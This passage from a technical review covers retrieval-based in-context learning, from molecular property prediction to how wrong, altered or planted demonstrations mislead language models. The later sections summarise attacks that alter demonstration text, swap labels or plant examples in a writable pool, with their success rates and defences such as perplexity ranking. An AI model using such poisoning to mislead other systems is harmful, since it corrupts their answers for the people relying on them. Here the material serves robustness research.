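Another system, from Xian, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MolRAG*, provides a comparison that MolE-RAG lacks. It retrieves up to four molecules and writes their similarity scores into the prompt along with their answers. In the more successful of its two prompts, it instructs the model to reason from the similarity principle. Xian and colleagues compared the results with a plain majority vote among the nearest neighbours:

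| Score (guessing = 50) | BACE | CYP450 | ToxCast | HIV | Tox21 | BBBP | MUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 51.9 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, four nearest | 72.3 | 72.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 54.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four nearest | 75.6 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 60.4 | 54.4 |
| Majority vote | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 51.0 |

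In Xian and colleagues' own figures, the vote was better than both language models on BACE and CYP450, and better than Llama on BBBP. This contradicts their statement that the models consistently outperform the vote. On the other four tasks, the models led by three to nine points, so they added something to their neighbours' labels there.

Llama's two largest gains from retrieval, about 20 points each, came on BACE and CYP450, the tasks where the vote did best, as expected if retrieval mainly helps where the pool already contains good answers. MUV is an exception. Llama gained 11 points there, reaching a still poor 56, although the vote was barely better than guessing.

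Predictions on the numerical tasks were poor. Llama's typical error for solubility was 4.1 logarithmic units with one neighbour and 3.3 (a factor of about 1,900) with four. Graph-based networks had errors of 1.2 to 1.3. For FreeSolv, the error fell from 18.1 with one neighbour to 6.1 with two, then stayed about the same with four. Xian and colleagues attribute the errors to weak arithmetic and trouble with units. MolE-RAG's models had smaller solubility errors, from 1.1 to 2.9, so the model or the prompt is probably part of the problem.

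Xian and colleagues attribute 95.4% of GPT-4o's errors to the retrieved information, and they describe its predictions as relying almost entirely on that information. This suggests that the model would have little else to base a prediction on when no stored example is close to the input.

A general rule, if correct, could hold for an input that has no close neighbour among the stored examples. In *PRINCIPIA*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare pairs of similar molecules and write down which structural difference might explain the difference in their properties. The model then looks for explanations that recur across a group of related molecules and turns them into a principle that it can apply to new queries. Kim and colleagues report better results than several other approaches in molecular property prediction and other fields. They also warn that observations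 cover only a small fraction of possible inputs, so a rule drawn from them can be incomplete or wrong elsewhere.

### Familiar molecules with an unfamiliar answer

A query can also be unfamiliar because the relationship between structure and answer is new to the model, even if the pool is full of similar molecules. Joe, Song and Chang (2026) studied this in *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, using seven language models and 56 tasks that they made by transforming the target values.

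The models predicted plain molecular weight almost perfectly, but they did so through shortcuts. Weight is easy to estimate from a SMILES string, because each additional carbon in a simple chain adds about 14 units. A nonlinear transformation breaks this pattern. Suppose the target is the square of the weight minus 100. Lengthening ethanol to 1-propanol raises the weight from 46 to 60 but lowers the target from 2,916 to 1,600, whereas the same change to a molecule that weighs 150 raises the target from 2,500 to 4,096. (This transformation is an invented example.)

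Nonlinear transformations reduced the accuracy of the language models more than that of conventional machine-learning methods, so the more accurate type of method depended on the task.

This seems to conflict with the sine-wave control by Busch and colleagues, in which three large models still beat a nearest-neighbour predictor. But Busch and colleagues gave their models 1,000 examples and point out that Joe and colleagues used orders of magnitude fewer. A model may need many examples to learn an unfamiliar relationship across its whole range, but a few close neighbours could be enough to predict a single query, since even a strongly curved function changes little over a short distance. Busch and colleagues drew their examples at random, so their results don't test whether a few close ones would be enough.

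Joe and colleagues also found that the structure–activity landscape index, which chemists use to measure activity cliffs, helped predict which tasks suited language models. The distribution of target values also helped. Someone with a pool of answered examples could calculate both before deciding whether to use a language model.

### When to withhold a prediction

If distance predicts error, a system can decline to answer when its nearest example is too far away. This lowers the average error on the queries it does answer, at the cost of answering fewer. Take an invented set of queries:

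| Distance to the nearest example | Share of queries | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 30% | 0.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 20% | 1.4 |

Answering every query gives an average error of 0.77. Withholding predictions for queries at a distance of more than 0.5 from the nearest stored example lowers the error to 0.61, with 80% of queries still answered. A cut-off of 0.3 lowers it to 0.5, but only half the queries are answered. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so withholding keeps the system from answering outside its reliable range but doesn't extend that range.

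The main support for this rule comes from Sheridan and colleagues, who studied conventional QSAR models. The steel experiment suggests that distance matters for language models too, but Wang and colleagues compared whole sets of predictions and didn't test a cut-off for individual ones. Researchers could easily test one with existing results by sorting the queries by distance and checking whether the error rises.

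The rule may work less well for language models. A model with good prior knowledge can be right about a molecule that resembles nothing in the pool. In Busch and colleagues' study, the larger models often predicted solubility correctly without any examples. The rule would reject such predictions needlessly. It would also fail to detect an activity cliff.

The choice of distance measure also matters. Chan and colleagues compared several kinds of fingerprint on validation data and found that the best one depended on the property. Fingerprints based on local atom groups worked best for BBBP, while those based on pairs of atoms and the distance between them worked best for solubility. A cut-off based on the wrong fingerprint could treat informative neighbours as distant or uninformative ones as close.

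With text, a perturbation such as a typo can make an ordinary question look far from every stored example and trigger the rejection rule. A similarity cut-off of 0.4 would have rejected most of the noisy requests in Dong and colleagues' tests. In those tests, ChatGPT did better with no demonstrations than with ones retrieved from the clean pool, so leaving out distant examples may sometimes be better than refusing to answer.

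Wang and colleagues propose repeated outputs as another warning sign, which can be detected without knowing the correct answers. They suggest using it to decide which materials to measure next. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from one model in three settings, and they didn't test whether the repeated predictions were less accurate than the others in the same setting. Repetition also shows up only across a batch of queries, so it can't flag a system's first prediction. Some repetition is legitimate, because different steels can have the same strength and models tend to round their answers.

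A fairer test would give every query demonstrations at a similar distance, then compare the errors of predictions that also appear for other queries with the errors of those that don't. It should also check how often the correct strengths repeat, so that a model isn't penalised for correct repetitions.

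## When the retrieved examples are wrong, altered or misleading

A stored example can be very close to the query and still make the prediction worse, because its answer may be wrong or someone may have changed its text. A cut-off on distance doesn't detect either problem. Relying on retrieved examples therefore shifts some of the risk of a wrong prediction from the query to the pool of stored examples.

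Retrieval also distributes wrong examples differently from random selection. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stored examples have wrong answers. If eight demonstrations are chosen at random, about 8% of prompts contain at least one wrong answer, whatever the query. Retrieval has a similar rate if the wrong answers are scattered, but they often come in groups, such as a series of compounds that a laboratory measured with a badly calibrated instrument. A query about that series could retrieve eight wrong answers, while most other queries retrieve none. Wrong answers are also harder to catch with retrieval, because hardly anyone checks all 10,000 stored examples, whereas a person can read through eight fixed demonstrations.

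### Altered demonstrations and swapped labels

Yu and colleagues also attacked the demonstrations without changing the query. They used the same six datasets and, in the main tests, eight demonstrations with LLaMA-2-7B. One attack changed up to 15% of the demonstrations' text but kept their labels. In one example from the paper, it changed "million" to "billion" in a claim about Slovenia's population. The claim's label, "false", was still correct, but the model's answer to a question about a territorial dispute flipped.

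Two other attacks changed the labels instead, and a fourth test filled half the pool with irrelevant text. The average attack success rates were:

| Attack success rate (%) | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 24.1 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| Swapped labels, no restriction | 88.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| Swapped labels, same mix of labels | 59.8 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
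| Irrelevant examples | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

With altered text, retrieval raised the success rate by 3.6 to 7.4 points, somewhat more than the 1% to 6% that Yu and colleagues mention in their text. Retrieval did better than random selection on SST-2 but worse on the other five datasets. It also lost on plain accuracy. Under this attack the model got 60.7% right with random demonstrations and 57.1% to 60.2% with retrieved ones, although retrieval had the higher accuracy before the attack. (BM25's 60.2% would be 58.6% if its success rate on SST-2 is correct, because the summary and detailed results disagree.)

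Extra demonstrations made matters worse. These are averages over the six datasets and, in the second row, the three retrievers:

| Accuracy with altered text in the demonstrations (%) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 59.0 |
| Retrieved | 61.2 | 59.2 | 58.1 | 55.5 |

Adding retrieved demonstrations raised accuracy when the attack was on the query, but it hurts against the other attack, perhaps because each added demonstration gives the attacker more text to change. The figures are approximate. The results for 16 random demonstrations on RTE and TREC are identical, including their standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

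Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model relying too much on retrieved examples. Their kNN-ICL method, which adds a direct vote of the neighbours, did far worse, with an attack success rate of 77.2%. They suggest that changing a demonstration shifts the model's output, which brings in different neighbours. This explanation must be incomplete, because the vote has too little weight to change the prediction when the model is confident of the right label.

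Demonstrations altered to mislead one model did not mislead others, so the threat is limited to attackers who can test their changes on the target model.

Swapped labels reduced accuracy much more. When the attack could change any label, average accuracy fell to about 8% with random demonstrations and 7% to 9% with retrieved ones, too low for the two methods to differ much. Some of this drop is a reasonable response to the prompt, because if most of the positive reviews are labeled "negative", the demonstrations describe a different task. Students who judged 100 such prompts got only 63% right.

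The other version of the attack had to keep the overall mix of labels, so a change from "true" to "false" needed a change in the opposite direction elsewhere. Retrieval's average advantage under this version comes entirely from TREC, where the attack's success rate was 40.6% with random demonstrations and 3% to 10% with retrieved ones. Without TREC, the averages are 63.7% for random demonstrations and 61.7% to 67.0% for the retrievers. TREC is probably an exception because of the rule about the label mix: if all eight retrieved questions have the same type, the attack has no two different labels to exchange.

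### Wrong answers in the pool

Most wrong answers in a pool are honest mistakes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, studied six tasks in which the model writes out an answer: two used general-knowledge questions, two used reading comprehension, and two asked for a database query or a computer command. They gave 20%, 40% or 60% of the stored examples a wrong answer, either an irrelevant one from a different task or a plausible but false one that ChatGPT had written.

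In one of their examples, the question is about the smallest units of living things and the demonstration is about the smallest unit of an organ. Llama-2-7B gave the same answer as the demonstration, whether that was "Cells", "Earth" or "tissues". This is the copying described earlier, and here it happened even when the demonstration's answer was wrong.

To repair the selection, Gao and colleagues proposed local perplexity ranking. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For an example written as the tokens z₁ to zₙ, question and answer together, it is

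$$\text{perplexity}(z) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})\Big)$$

A wrong answer usually raises the perplexity, but so does a hard question. A correct solution to a mathematics problem may be more surprising than a wrong answer about daily life. Comparing an example only with its own neighbours should cancel most of this difference, since similar questions tend to be about equally hard. The method works as follows:

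1. Choose candidate demonstrations in the usual way, for example the nearest neighbours of the query.
2. For each candidate, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
3. Compute the perplexity of all five examples and rank them from lowest to highest.
4. Keep the candidate if its rank divided by five is below 50%, which means first or second place.
5. Otherwise, replace it with the closest of its neighbours that passes the same test.

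In a made-up example, a candidate has a perplexity of 14, and its neighbours, from nearest to farthest, have perplexities of 9, 12, 8 and 11. The candidate ranks last, so the method replaces it. The neighbours with 8 and 9 both qualify as replacements, and the method picks the one with 9 because it is closer.

The scores below are percentages of exactly matching answers, averaged over the six tasks:

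| Share of wrong answers in the pool | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant answers: random | 35.9 | 30.6 | 22.4 | 14.4 |
| Irrelevant answers: nearest | 42.6 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 15.4 |
| Irrelevant answers: nearest, with ranking | 42.2 | 40.1 | 34.7 | 26.9 |
| Plausible answers: random | 35.9 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 27.3 |
| Plausible answers: nearest | 42.6 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| Plausible answers: nearest, with ranking | 42.2 | 40.7 | 38.2 | 34.2 |

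The nearest examples still beat random ones on average, but with irrelevant answers their lead shrank from nearly seven points to one. On the geography questions from GeoQuery, the lead fell from 16 points with a clean pool to zero when 40% of the answers were wrong, and at 60% the nearest examples did four points worse than random ones. With wrong answers in the pool, eight demonstrations generally did worse than two.

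Ranking recovered a large part of the loss. The biggest gain was on SCIQ, a set of science questions, where 60% irrelevant answers had reduced the score from 68.6 to 29.3 and ranking raised it to 48.1. With a clean pool, ranking lowered scores by only half a point on average. A small drop is expected because, when all five answers are correct, any of them is about equally likely to rank first, so the method replaces roughly three candidates in five with slightly less similar examples.

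The ranking depends on most answers being right. When 90% of the answers were irrelevant, it raised the average for nearest-neighbour selection on four of the tasks only from 6.3 to 7.2. It also helped little with a small model, OPT-1.3B, whose perplexities are presumably less reliable. Ranking a larger group of 100 candidates by perplexity worked better when 60% of the answers were irrelevant, but it worked worse when the pool was clean or had few errors, and it took five times as long.

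For molecules, a model may also be unable to predict a compound's measured potency, so a wrong value would seem about as likely as the right one. When it can make a prediction, it could still discard a correct measurement at an activity cliff, where similar compounds have very different potencies.

Earlier researchers had found that wrong labels on the examples in a prompt do little harm in classification. Gao and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, on film reviews and news topics. Wrong labels barely hurt accuracy when the examples were chosen at random, but clearly hurt it when they were the nearest neighbours of the input. A likely reason is that the model follows an example's label mainly when the example resembles the input.

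### Correct examples that do harm

An example can also mislead when its answer is right. Qiu and colleagues edited the inputs of demonstrations but made sure the answers were still correct. They reversed the sentiment of film-review sentences and updated the labels, added distracting facts to logic problems and reordered the premises, and added irrelevant numbers to arithmetic problems. They replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the demonstrations with the edited versions. They chose the demonstrations at random, so the resulting losses are not specific to retrieval.

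With 32 demonstrations from the film-review set SST-2, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 100.0% when all were clean. It fell to 98.5% with a quarter of them edited, 95.0% with half, 80.3% with three quarters and 56.9% with all. The model scored 96.4% without demonstrations, so using only correct but edited examples was much worse than using none. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.9% to 66.0%. Larger and newer models were mostly unaffected, with Llama-3.1-70B staying at 100% and Qwen3.5-27B losing 0.6 points.

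The losses on the other tasks were smaller, with one exception:

| Task | Model | All clean | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard logic problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Hard logic problems | Qwen2.5-14B | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Hard logic problems | Qwen3.5-27B | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Complex arithmetic | Llama-2-7B | 50.5% | 28.2% |
| Complex arithmetic | Llama-2-13B | 55.9% | 56.1% |
| Complex arithmetic | Llama-2-70B | 53.4% | 55.9% |

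The edits made almost no difference on easy logic problems. On hard ones, Qwen2.5-14B still did much better with edited demonstrations than with none (56.5%).

The edits lowered accuracy more when they barely changed the form of a sentence. Qiu and colleagues made a second set in which the edited sentences were longer and looked less like the originals. For example, "this film is wonderful" became a long sentence starting "I can't say". With this set, accuracy on SST-2 fell less at low perturbation ratios. They suggest that an example that looks like the others is harder for a model to discount. This is a problem for retrieval because an edited example that closely resembles its original is also likely to stay in the top k.

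The position of the edited examples also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B got 72.9% right when the edited examples were placed randomly and 58.1% when they were placed closest to the query. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that small models are influenced most by recent examples. But Llama-3.1-8B did worst when the edited examples came first, so putting the most similar example last, a common choice in retrieval, isn't always the riskiest order.

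### Why the same edits can help

The edited demonstrations usually became useful when the queries had undergone the same kind of edit:

| Accuracy on SST-2 (%) | Original queries, clean examples | Original queries, edited examples | Edited queries, clean examples | Edited queries, edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
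| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100.0 | 92.1 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 99.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 28.8 |

On edited queries, 11 of the 15 models did better with edited examples than with clean examples. Three did worse, including the two at the bottom of the table. Guessing would get about half right, so Qwen3.5-2B, at 15.8%, was systematically wrong, perhaps because it gave the sentiment the sentence had before the edit.

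Clean examples, meanwhile, could be harmful. Llama-2-7B got 93.6% of the edited queries right with no demonstrations and only 48.0% with clean ones.

Qiu and colleagues explain the reversal with a quantity m, the share of the model's total weight that falls on edited examples. If example i has weight wᵢ and I is the set of edited examples, then

$$m = \sum_{i \in I} w_i, \qquad \Delta R_i \approx -\frac{w_i\,(1-m)}{1-w_i}\cdot\frac{\partial R}{\partial m}$$

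R is the model's error rate, and ΔRᵢ is how much removing the edited example i would raise it, so a positive value means the example is useful. Everything in the fraction is positive when some clean examples remain, so the sign of ΔRᵢ depends only on whether more weight on edited examples raises the error. It does for original queries, which makes the example harmful, but it usually lowers the error for edited queries, which makes the same example useful.

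The formula also suggests why retrieval could increase the danger from a single bad example. In the earlier attention example, the closest of three demonstrations had 72.7% of the weight. If only that one is edited, m is 0.727, even though only a third of the demonstrations are edited. Nobody has measured these weights in the experiments, though, and Qiu and colleagues call the account an explanatory abstraction.

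DARD, the defence that adds altered examples to the pool, keeps the originals and uses a retriever to choose which version suits each query, so an unaltered query can still retrieve unaltered examples. In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues instead replaced the originals regardless of the query. When both clean and messy queries are likely, adding altered examples is safer than replacing clean ones with them.

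### Irrelevant examples

Off-topic examples lower accuracy only slightly. Yu and colleagues replaced half of the stored examples with sentences from news articles. With eight demonstrations, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points for random selection and by 3.8 to 5.2 points for retrieval. Retrieval was still slightly more accurate, at 77.5% to 78.3% compared with 76.9% for random selection.

A retriever should skip most irrelevant text because it doesn't resemble the query, but some gets through because it shares a word with the query. One printed prompt, for example, pairs a question about mad cow disease with a news item about a motorcyclist who hit a cow. Retrieval also has fewer good neighbours to choose from when half the pool is useless, which may account for part of its larger drop.

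As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced film reviews in the examples with irrelevant, neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." Even with all 32 replaced, Llama-2-7B got 85.6% right, compared with 56.9% when the examples were edited reviews. Most newer models lost no accuracy. An irrelevant example is thus much less harmful than a relevant question with an irrelevant answer, which the model may copy.

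### When the exchange is worthwhile

The results for LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations put the gains and losses on the same scale:

| Average accuracy (%) | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 79.9 | 81.4 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| Altered queries | 33.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Altered text in the demonstrations | 60.7 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| Irrelevant examples in the pool | 76.9 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.3 |

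Retrieval is four to five points more accurate than random selection under attacks on the query, but up to 3.6 points less accurate under attacks on the demonstrations. With no attack, it leads by a smaller margin. If some prompts contain altered demonstrations and the rest are clean, SBERT's average accuracy stays above that of random selection until nearly half of all prompts are attacked. The other two retrievers also stay ahead until more than 40% are attacked.

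This calculation assumes that an attacker reaches random and retrieved demonstrations equally often, which makes retrieval look safer than it is if outsiders can add to the pool. If ten of 10,000 examples were planted, fewer than 1% of prompts with eight random demonstrations would contain any of them. But if the planted examples closely resemble a particular query, a retriever could put several of them in that query's prompt.

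Retrieval is therefore a good choice when trusted people maintain the pool and the messy or hostile input comes from the query. If the pool contains honest errors, checking or ranking the examples is a better response than going back to random selection, which suffers from the same errors. If anyone can write to the pool and nobody reviews it, a small fixed set of checked demonstrations is probably safer, even if it lowers accuracy on ordinary queries by a few points.
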